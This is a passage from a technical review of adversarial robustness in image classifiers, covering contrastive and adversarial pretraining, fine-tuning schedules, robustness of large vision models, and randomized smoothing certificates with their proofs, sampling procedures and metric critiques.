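where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss needs no labels, so an attacker can raise it without labels too. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, survey many variants of this idea, some of which alter the features instead of the pixels and aim at better standard accuracy. The version that worked best for Jiang and colleagues uses both kinds of pairs:

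$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x_1,x_2)+\max_{\|\delta_1\|_\infty,\|\delta_2\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(x_1+\delta_1,\,x_2+\delta_2)\Big].$$

For each batch, the trainer runs five steps of PGD on both views to make the network's features for them as dissimilar as possible. It then adds the loss on the attacked views to the loss on the clean ones and updates the weights. Clean and attacked images produce features with very different statistics, so the network uses separate normalization settings for each and shares all its other weights between them.

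With every CIFAR-10 label available, this pretraining raised robust accuracy from 49.36% to 52.82%. In a larger network, it raised robust accuracy only from 55.46% to 56.72%. The pretraining helped far more when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues added it to a method similar to Uesato and colleagues' UAT++.

| CIFAR-10 labels | Robust accuracy without pretraining | With contrastive pretraining |
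|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.43% | 51.09% |
| 1% | 30.46% | 50.67% |

With 1% of the labels, standard accuracy also rose from 41.88% to 75.66%. Both the network that assigns the pseudo-labels and the final network start from the pretrained weights, so much of the gain probably comes from better pseudo-labels. When there are enough labels to produce good pseudo-labels without pretraining, pretraining and pseudo-labelling provide largely overlapping benefits.

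### More data, better features or a better start?

Pretraining could make a classifier more robust because the network trains on more images, because it learns features that transfer, or because its pretrained weights are a good starting point for adversarial training.

Pretraining can improve robustness without extra data, since contrastive pretraining added about three points using only the task's own images. When Chen, Liu and colleagues increased the pretraining set from 30,000 to 150,000 images, robust accuracy rose by just 0.97 points. Extra images also don't have to show the classes of the task. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, such as dog breeds and trucks, and lost only 1.04 points in a smaller network. In robust self-training, by contrast, random images from the web brought almost no gain. Pretraining can use images from outside the ten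 classes because, unlike pseudo-labelling, it doesn't have to assign each image to one of them.

Freezing the pretrained weights tests the features directly, because the weights can't then serve as a starting point for further training. Hendrycks and colleagues froze their adversarially pretrained network and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10. It reached a robust accuracy of 46.6%, slightly higher than the baseline with all layers trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reached 26.1%. Robust features learned on ImageNet therefore transfer to other images. Tuning all the layers added another 11 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so the frozen features account for only part of the gain.

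The best evidence about the starting point comes from *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), which applied adversarial fine-tuning to six networks with standard pretraining. The fine-tuning often failed, much as it had on Pets. With ordinary fine-tuning, networks begin to learn the new task in the first epoch. With adversarial fine-tuning at an attack limit of 4/255, they began around epoch 10 on Caltech, a dataset of varied objects, around epoch 25 on car models, and after epoch 30 of 50 on aircraft variants. Final accuracy was worse when learning began later.

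Their remedy is to leave the pretrained weights and the data alone and raise the attack limit gradually. At epoch $t$ of 50, with a final limit $\epsilon_g$, the limit is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\epsilon_g & 12\le t<37\\[4pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge 37.\end{cases}$$

The network learns the task first and becomes robust afterwards. The perturbation limit has to increase slowly, because going straight from zero to the full limit usually made accuracy collapse. The table gives standard and robust accuracy at 4/255 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

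| Pretraining | Attack limit in fine-tuning | Aircraft | Cars | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed | 7.6% / 4.5% | 69.6% / 43.2% | 83.3% / 61.5% |
| Standard | Gradual | 78.4% / 38.0% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 89.4% / 61.5% |
| Adversarial | Fixed | 78.3% / 62.0% | 86.1% / 68.4% | 85.2% / 67.1% |

The first two rows start from identical weights, so the features cannot explain the difference of more than 33 points in robust accuracy on aircraft. The standard features were good enough for 38%, but a strong attack at the start of fine-tuning spoiled them before the network could use them. Adversarial pretraining avoids that problem and still gives better results than the gradual schedule, by 24 points on aircraft but only about 6 on the easy Caltech task. (These figures come from a ten-step attack, and AutoAttack would probably lower them.)

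Gradual schedules do not always raise robust accuracy. Across all the networks and datasets at 4/255, the fixed limit gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases, though the schedule gave higher standard accuracy in all 30.

The length of fine-tuning explains much of the remaining disagreement. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, each with two adversarial losses. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or trained only the last layer, adversarially pretrained networks took the top three places. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt with standard supervised pretraining came first, and the best adversarially pretrained network came ninth. This fits the earlier results, in which Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs and needed adversarial pretraining, while Chen, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 100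 and did not.

The ranking contradicts Ngnawé and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. It combines standard accuracy with accuracy under l-infinity, l2 and other attacks and under blur, noise and similar damage, so a network can rank first without being the most robust to l-infinity attacks. The study also tuned each network's learning rates separately. The top-ranked network used TRADES, whose loss on unaltered images may have helped the network learn the task early.

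The best-performing network was also pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is larger than the 1,000-class version used for all the adversarially pretrained networks, so more data might explain its lead. Results for a smaller ConvNeXt make that doubtful. Its accuracy with TRADES, averaged over all datasets and types of change, was 52% after pretraining on the 1,000-class version, 50% after ImageNet-22k and 55% after both in turn.

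Adversarial fine-tuning may mostly change how a network uses its features. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that it changed which parts of an image the network attended to and did not fundamentally change the features they extracted from its layers. But they trained on image corruptions, so the finding may not hold for worst-case attacks.

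### Are large pretrained models robust by themselves?

Many systems now train only a small classifier on the features of a large public vision model, whose weights stay frozen. These vision models were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and they do fairly well against visible changes that are not tailored to them. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, an average of 10.3% of attacks succeeded against the largest DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on curated images. This was the lowest rate among 36 models. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images, taken from the web, nearly matched it.

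Data quality seems to matter as much as quantity. Zimmerli and colleagues found that most CLIP models, which learn to match web images with their captions, were less robust than expected from the size of their training sets. For a given CLIP architecture, more data nearly always improved robustness. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 cannot isolate the effect of curation, because the two also differ in their training tasks.

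Pretrained models appear less robust to attacks that use gradients. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tests detectors that use frozen models to identify AI-generated images. Detectors using DINOv2 were the hardest to fool, but attacks on them still succeeded up to 62% of the time. The paper attributes their relative robustness to DINOv2's training on whole images and patches together, but does not train a matched model to test this explanation.

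A larger model does not always help under such attacks either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares three sizes of DINOv2 at spotting defects in product photographs, with a defence in place and a twenty-step attack at 8/255. The smallest model, with 22 million parameters, did best, and its lead was wider under attack than without one, possibly because small changes to the input grow as they pass through more layers.

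A model that does better on ordinary tests is not necessarily more robust. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked the images given to two models that answer questions about pictures. In their set-up, Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack.

Attackers can also target a pretrained model that several tasks share. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack that makes a vision transformer attend to irrelevant parts of an image. The attack lowered performance on several tasks at once, and the attacker did not need to know which task the model would be used for.

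Adversarial fine-tuning makes these models more robust, but they start from a low level of robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) applies it to CLIP using web images and their captions, as in CLIP's original training, and tests the model on datasets it wasn't specifically trained on. The average robust accuracy was 35.61%, and extra terms in the loss raised it to 38.39%. Perturbations were limited to 1/255, a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet. None of these results suggests that scale has made adversarial training unnecessary.

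### What robustness costs in standard accuracy

Bunzel's comparison of 186 robust models with ordinary ones gives the best overall estimate of how much standard accuracy robust models lose. One can measure this loss by comparing each robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, where a published figure exists, or by comparing the ten most robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any kind.

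| Dataset and limit | Average loss, same architecture | Average loss, ten most robust against best ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 7.9 points | 5.9 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 points | 13.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 14.0 points | 21.2 points |

At the same limit of 8/255, the accuracy loss is larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, probably because some CIFAR-100 classes are very similar and an attacker can more easily push an image from one to another. Comparing models with the same architecture is the fairer way to measure the effect of adversarial training, but it may understate the loss because some of the robust models had extra training data and their ordinary counterparts often did not. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bunzel found the smallest gap to the best ordinary classifier, 4.3 points, for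 a system that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that an adversarially trained ConvNeXt with 198 million parameters correctly classified 78.8% of 1,000 unaltered ImageNet test images and 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison has a standard accuracy of 91.0%.

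Pretraining can reduce this loss of standard accuracy, though in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues it improved only robust accuracy. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered standard accuracy by 15 points after standard pretraining and 5 after adversarial pretraining, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of a standard pretrained network. Their attack was weak, so the loss at 8/255 would be larger. The fine-tuning schedule also affects the balance between standard and robust accuracy. When Ngnawé and colleagues used the gradual limit on their adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt, standard accuracy on aircraft rose from 78.3% to 80.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 62.0% to 49.7%.

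## How does randomized smoothing prove robustness, and what does the proof leave out?

A stronger attack can lower a classifier's empirical robust accuracy, but not the certified accuracy that randomized smoothing provides. The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works internally, so it applies to networks of any size. But the guarantee covers only small l2 changes, and computing it requires running the network thousands of times per image.

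### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The standard form of the method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let $f$ be the base classifier, which can be any function from images to classes. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most probable answer of $f$ under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

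The noise level $\sigma$ is the same for every image. Write $p_A$ for the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ for that of the runner-up. The theorem is that $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$.

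Suppose pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma=0.5$, and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". The radius is then $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single value by 163 of its 255 levels, or 100 values by 16 levels each, and the smoothed classifier would still output "cat".

### Why the answer cannot change sooner

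Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a short proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier outputs a particular class on noisy copies of an image $x$. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so $p(x)$ can change only gradually, and the proof gives the maximum rate of change.

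1. Take $\sigma=1$ for simplicity, and let $h$ equal 1 wherever the base classifier chooses the class and 0 elsewhere. If the image moves in a direction $u$ of length 1, then $p(x)$ changes at the rate $\mathbb{E}[h(x+\varepsilon)\,(\varepsilon\cdot u)]$.
2. Among all base classifiers with the same probability $p$, this rate is highest for the one that chooses the class exactly where $\varepsilon\cdot u$ is largest. Any other arrangement swaps some points with a large value of $\varepsilon\cdot u$ for points with a smaller one. The region is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $u$, and the rate is $\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian bell curve.
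3. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ has slope $1/\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$ at $p$. By the chain rule, $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ therefore changes at a rate of at most 1.

With noise level $\sigma$ the maximum rate is $1/\sigma$, so for any change $\delta$

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(p(x+\delta))-\Phi^{-1}(p(x))\big| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

The attack can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. In the worst case, the two values meet when $\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, which is $R$.

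In the cat example, an attack of length 0.32 can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from 1.28 to no less than 0.64, so at least 74% of the noisy copies still get the answer "cat". An attack of length 0.64 can lower that share to one half.

Earlier researchers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius, $R$, cannot be improved without more information about the base classifier. For any change longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ whose smoothed version changes its answer. This worst case is the half-space from step 2. A neural network's boundaries are not flat, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond $R$.

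### Prediction and certification by sampling

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to predict a class and another, which takes more computation, to certify a radius.

The prediction procedure, PREDICT, runs the base classifier on $n$ noisy copies of the input and counts the predictions for each class. It returns the most frequent class only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies split between two classes and a permitted failure rate of 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

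CERTIFY works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent answer as the candidate class.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often it chooses that class. Using fresh copies keeps a lucky first sample from inflating the count.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise abstain.

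The last step simplifies the theorem by setting $p_B=1-p_A$, the highest probability the runner-up could have, which gives a radius of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This radius is smaller than the full formula gives when several classes share the remaining probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified formula certifies nothing if $p_A$ is one half or less, even when the runner-up is far behind. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.45$ and $p_B=0.2$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18, but CERTIFY abstains.

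Estimating $p_A$ from samples reduces the radius only slightly in the cat example. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the answer "cat", the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The reduction is much larger for an image on which the base classifier never errs. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993. The radius is then $3.8\sigma$, which is 1.9 for $\sigma=0.5$, although the true radius could be infinite. More samples raise this cap very slowly, and reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million.

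The guarantee is probabilistic. For each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that unlucky noise makes CERTIFY return a radius that is too large. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this allows up to ten invalid certificates on average. An attacker can't raise the failure rate through the choice of perturbation, because the bound holds for every input.

However, an attacker may be able to make the system abstain. Just inside the certified radius, the leading class may have barely more than half the votes, which is too few for PREDICT to return an answer. A system that has to answer every time would need to certify a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a clear margin. Certification also abstains quite often. According to Salman and colleagues, Cohen's best CIFAR-10 classifier at a radius of 0.25 abstained on 8% of test images, and the best one at 1.0 abstained on 29.5%.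 Certified accuracy counts these abstentions as errors.

### From l2 to l-infinity

Gaussian noise gives an l2 guarantee, while most work on adversarial training uses l-infinity limits. One can be converted into the other. Moving each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by at most $2/255$ changes the image by an l2 length of at most

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.435.$$

A classifier certified at an l2 radius of 0.435 is also certified against every l-infinity perturbation of 2/255. Salman and colleagues used this to certify 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with a standard accuracy of 86.2%.

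Certified accuracy falls sharply when the conversion is applied to larger limits. The usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, and Cohen's best classifier at a radius of 1.75 had a certified accuracy of only 10%. The required radius also grows with the size of the image. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, an l-infinity limit of just 1/255 requires an l2 radius of about 1.5. Later work extended smoothing to other norms by using other kinds of noise, but each certificate covers only the changes specified in its theorem. An l2 certificate gives little protection against a small rotation, which can change many pixel values substantially.

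### Why the base classifier must recognize noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but one that classifies noisy images poorly gets no useful certificates. The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the cat example. Training only on clean images does not prepare a network for this much noise.

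Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect at this noise level. After smoothing, a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images classified 8.4% of test images correctly, counting abstentions as errors. The same architecture trained on noisy images reached 63.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same level as in certification. In their view, smoothing reduces the unsolved problem of adversarial robustness to ordinary supervised learning, since the only remaining task is to classify noisy images well. Extra training data, pretraining, and a model that removes the noise before classification can all help with this task. They can raise $p_A$, and by the theorem a higher $p_A$ gives a larger radius.

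### Choosing the noise level

A higher $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p_A$, but also hides more of the image and so lowers $p_A$. The table shows the certified accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy images, as reported in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The column for radius 0 gives the share of images classified correctly with a certificate of any radius.

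| Noise level $\sigma$ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |

The zeros result from the sampling cap of $3.8\sigma$. No noise level is best at every radius, so whoever deploys the classifier has to decide in advance which attack sizes matter most. Certifying any images at a radius of 2.0 lowers accuracy at radius 0 by about 30 points compared with the lowest noise level.

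Raising $\sigma$ further eventually makes the certificates worse at every radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains why with simple geometric examples. If a class occupies a bounded or narrow region, strong noise moves most copies of its images into the surrounding classes. The region shrinks in the smoothed classifier and eventually disappears, even if the base classifier classified it perfectly. In the experiments, the average certified radius stopped growing at a $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1.0.

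### The trouble with average certified radius

Tables of accuracies at several radii are hard to compare, so many researchers summarize them with the average certified radius. This is the mean radius over the test set, with zero for every image that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences. Ten of them adapted the base classifier and reported a new best result, and seven of those based that claim on this average alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

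The average certified radius can be higher for a useless classifier than for an accurate one. Suppose two classes are equally common and $\sigma=1$. One classifier always gives the same answer, so noise never changes its output, but it is wrong on half the images. The other chooses the right class on 90% of noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version is always right. The table gives their average certified radii for different numbers of samples.

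| Samples per image | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice, and with more than 200 samples the constant classifier always ranks first. Its average grows without limit because more samples keep raising the cap for the half of the images it classifies correctly.

Realistic classifiers have the same problem in a milder form, because $\Phi^{-1}$ is very steep near 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 on a hard image adds nothing.

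To show how far this can go, Sun and colleagues designed a training method that discards the hard images partway through to concentrate on the easy ones. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, it raised the average certified radius from 0.562 to 0.760, slightly above every published method they tested. Accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.7% to 59.3%, but certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, so the higher average reflected a real improvement at large radii. They accept that the field has made progress. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of $p_A$ over the test set.

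### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certification does not yet make AI systems secure and may give users false confidence. Their main objection is that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If an attacker has pushed a picture of a cat deep into the region for "dog", CERTIFY can return "dog" with a large radius. A classifier that always gives the same answer can certify every input. Someone who receives an image without its true label therefore can't use the certificate to tell whether the image is genuine.

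Critics also raise practical objections. An attacker can choose a norm that the certificate doesn't cover. In the cat example, the l2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to l-infinity perturbations up to just under 3/255, so attacks at 8/255 remain possible. Many certified radii are so small that larger attacks would still be invisible to people. Certificates can also help an attacker by showing where not to look for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues advise showing certificates only to trusted users.

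The objection about wrong answers applies to individual certificates in use, not to certified accuracy, which counts only test images that the classifier gets right. Even for individual certificates, the objection is weaker if we know how much an attacker can change an image. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the image received has a certified radius of 0.64. The original image then lies within the certified region, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attack did not cause the error. An attack can change a correct answer into a certified wrong one only if it is at least as large as the certified radius.

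This reply depends on the attacker keeping to the limit, and real attackers have no reason to. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for attackers within the certified norm and distance. They respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by saying that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards, which could reduce security by more than the certificate adds. Their mathematical objections are sound, but this prediction about users is a conjecture, because they offer no evidence on how often it happens.

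### Noise that depends on the image

Some images stay recognizable under heavier noise than others, so it would make sense to choose $\sigma$ separately for each image. But trying several values and keeping the one with the largest radius breaks the proof, because the theorem compares $g(x)$ with $g(x+\delta)$ under the same noise. If the system chooses a different $\sigma$ for the attacked image, it uses a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate for $x$ does not cover.

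*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a two-dimensional counterexample in which an earlier method certifies one point with a radius of well over 50, yet gives a different answer at another point within that radius. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of the same flaw in later methods. Some researchers had fixed it by storing every certified region and reusing that region's noise level for any later input that fell inside, but this makes the answers depend on the order in which images arrive.

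Three members of the team that criticized the average certified radius found a better solution. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $\sigma$ can vary as long as it is constant near the image being certified. Their system has two stages:

1. A smoothed classifier with a fixed, high noise level chooses $\sigma$ for the image from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. CERTIFY gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which this choice cannot change.
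2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen $\sigma$ to classify the image. CERTIFY gives a radius $R_c$ for its answer.

The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each stage may fail with a probability of at most 0.05%, which keeps the total at or below 0.1%. The proofs were also checked with the proof assistant Lean, so the flaw in the earlier methods should not recur here.

The ImageNet results show the benefit of this flexibility. Multiscale, an earlier method, always chooses the highest noise level at which it can certify the image.

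| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing comes close to the lower fixed noise level at small radii and can still certify some images at a radius of 2.0. It is not the best method at any single radius, even though its classifier had extra fine-tuning and the fixed-noise classifiers did not. It is useful when the attack size is unknown, but a fixed $\sigma$ is still better for defending against one particular attack size. With 10,000 samples, dual smoothing took 22.6 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image, and standard smoothing took 14.1 seconds.

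### Cheaper certification

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics processor. At that rate, the CIFAR-10 test set takes nearly 42 hours, and on ImageNet they certified only 500 images. Certification still typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), and *RRISE* (2026) still describes it as too computationally demanding for systems that have to respond quickly. Predicting an ImageNet label without certifying it took Cohen's group only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. Because the copies are independent, many processors can share the work.

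Adaptive sampling can save time without weakening the guarantee. For many images, a few hundred noisy copies are enough to determine whether they reach a given radius. The system can stop early on these images because it uses confidence bounds that stay valid however often it checks them. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a method of this kind reduced certification time on CIFAR-10 from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell only from 41.4% to 40.9%.

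Replacing the samples with an estimate is riskier, because a radius that is too large is no longer a certificate. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling. Its predicted radius was too large for about a fifth of CIFAR-10 test images, exceeding the radius from actual sampling by roughly 30% on average.

Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method of Lin and colleagues, runs the network only once per image. It assumes that the network's internal features respond linearly to noise, calculates how the noise would spread the class scores, and approximates the result with a standard probability distribution over the classes. It then draws 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes very little time, to estimate $p_A$ for Cohen's formula. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the time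 for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4, a 494-fold speedup.

Lin and colleagues also report remarkably high accuracies for a network trained only on clean images. With $\sigma=0.5$, these are 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0. Direct sampling of a network of the same kind, also trained without noise, gave 8.4% and 0%. Direct sampling measures the quantity the theorem is about, so the approximation must be badly wrong here. This is expected, because a straight-line approximation works for small changes and this noise is very large.

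Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one part of the error, the step from the spread of scores to the standard distribution. The bound assumes that the spread is small, does not cover the straight-line assumption, and is not used to calculate the radius. The 99.9% confidence level accounts only for chance in drawing from the approximate distribution. The method is fast, but its radii are unproven estimates, and they appear to be far too large for networks trained on clean images.

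## What do pretraining and unlabelled data add to randomized smoothing?

Extra training data can raise certified accuracy as well as empirical robust accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the gains come mostly at small radii. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues gained 3 to 5 points of certified accuracy when they trained a base classifier with the same 500,000 pseudo-labelled web images they had used for adversarial training.

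### Stability training with unlabelled images

Cohen and colleagues had trained their base classifier to give the correct label to noisy images. Carmon and colleagues used a different loss, called stability training, which takes the TRADES loss and replaces the attack with random noise:

$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+z)\big).$$

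The network learns the correct label from the clean image, and the penalty trains it to make the same prediction on noisy copies. Carmon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 6 and $\sigma$ to 0.25. Each training step takes much less compute than in adversarial training because there is no attack to run.

The method is otherwise robust self-training, with this loss in the final step. To measure what the unlabelled images added, Carmon and colleagues also trained a network with the same loss and architecture on only the labelled images.

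| Training images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy at l-infinity 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labelled | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| The same, plus 500,000 unlabelled | 80.7% | 63.8% |

Results from three training runs differed by about a point at most, so the gain of 5.2 points is too large to be chance. The network with unlabelled images trained for eight times as many steps, but this probably doesn't explain the gain, since the other network did not improve when trained two or four times as long. Unlabelled images had helped adversarial training partly by preventing overfitting. Stability training showed no overfitting even without them, so the images must have helped in some other way.

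The choice of loss mattered more than the unlabelled images. With labelled images only, switching from Cohen's loss to stability training lowered standard accuracy by about 3 points but raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points. A comparison with Cohen's published network would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the extra data.

Carmon and colleagues again compared pseudo-labels with true labels on SVHN, where the true labels of the additional images are known. At an l2 radius of 0.435, certified accuracy was 65.0% without the additional images, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with true labels. Adding the images with pseudo-labels therefore gave 94% of the gain from adding them with true labels, almost the same share as in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels and the unlabelled images matched the certified accuracy of training with all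 50,000 labels.

Irrelevant images did no harm in Carmon and colleagues' adversarial training, but they could harm stability training. When the group replaced 80% or more of the selected images with random ones from the web, certified accuracy fell below that of a network trained without unlabelled data. When half of the images were relevant, certified accuracy was still higher than that network's. Cutout and AutoAugment, the two forms of data augmentation that the group tested, barely changed certified accuracy.

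### Attacking the smoothed classifier

Random noise rarely points in the worst direction for the classifier, so Salman and colleagues added an attack to training. Their method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier rather than the base classifier because the certificate applies to the smoothed one.

Let $F(x)_y$ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$. The attack looks for an image $x'$ near $x$ that makes this probability, averaged over noisy copies, as low as possible:

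$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\; -\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[F(x'+z)_y\big].$$

Cohen and colleagues had earlier suggested an objective that looks almost the same, but takes the logarithm before averaging:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[-\log F(x'+z)_y\big].$$

An example with two classes shows why the order matters. Suppose the attacker can choose between two altered images of a cat. For image A, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 on every noisy copy. For image B, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on four copies out of five and 0.0001 on the fifth.

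| Altered image | Logarithm after averaging | Logarithm before averaging | Smoothed classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.92 | "dog", on every copy |
| B | 0.33 | 1.93 | "cat", on 80% of copies |

An attacker who averages before taking the logarithm chooses A and fools the smoothed classifier. If the attacker takes the logarithm first, the loss on a single copy can grow without limit, so the attacker chooses B and the attack fails. Cohen's group had found attacks that take the logarithm first ineffective.

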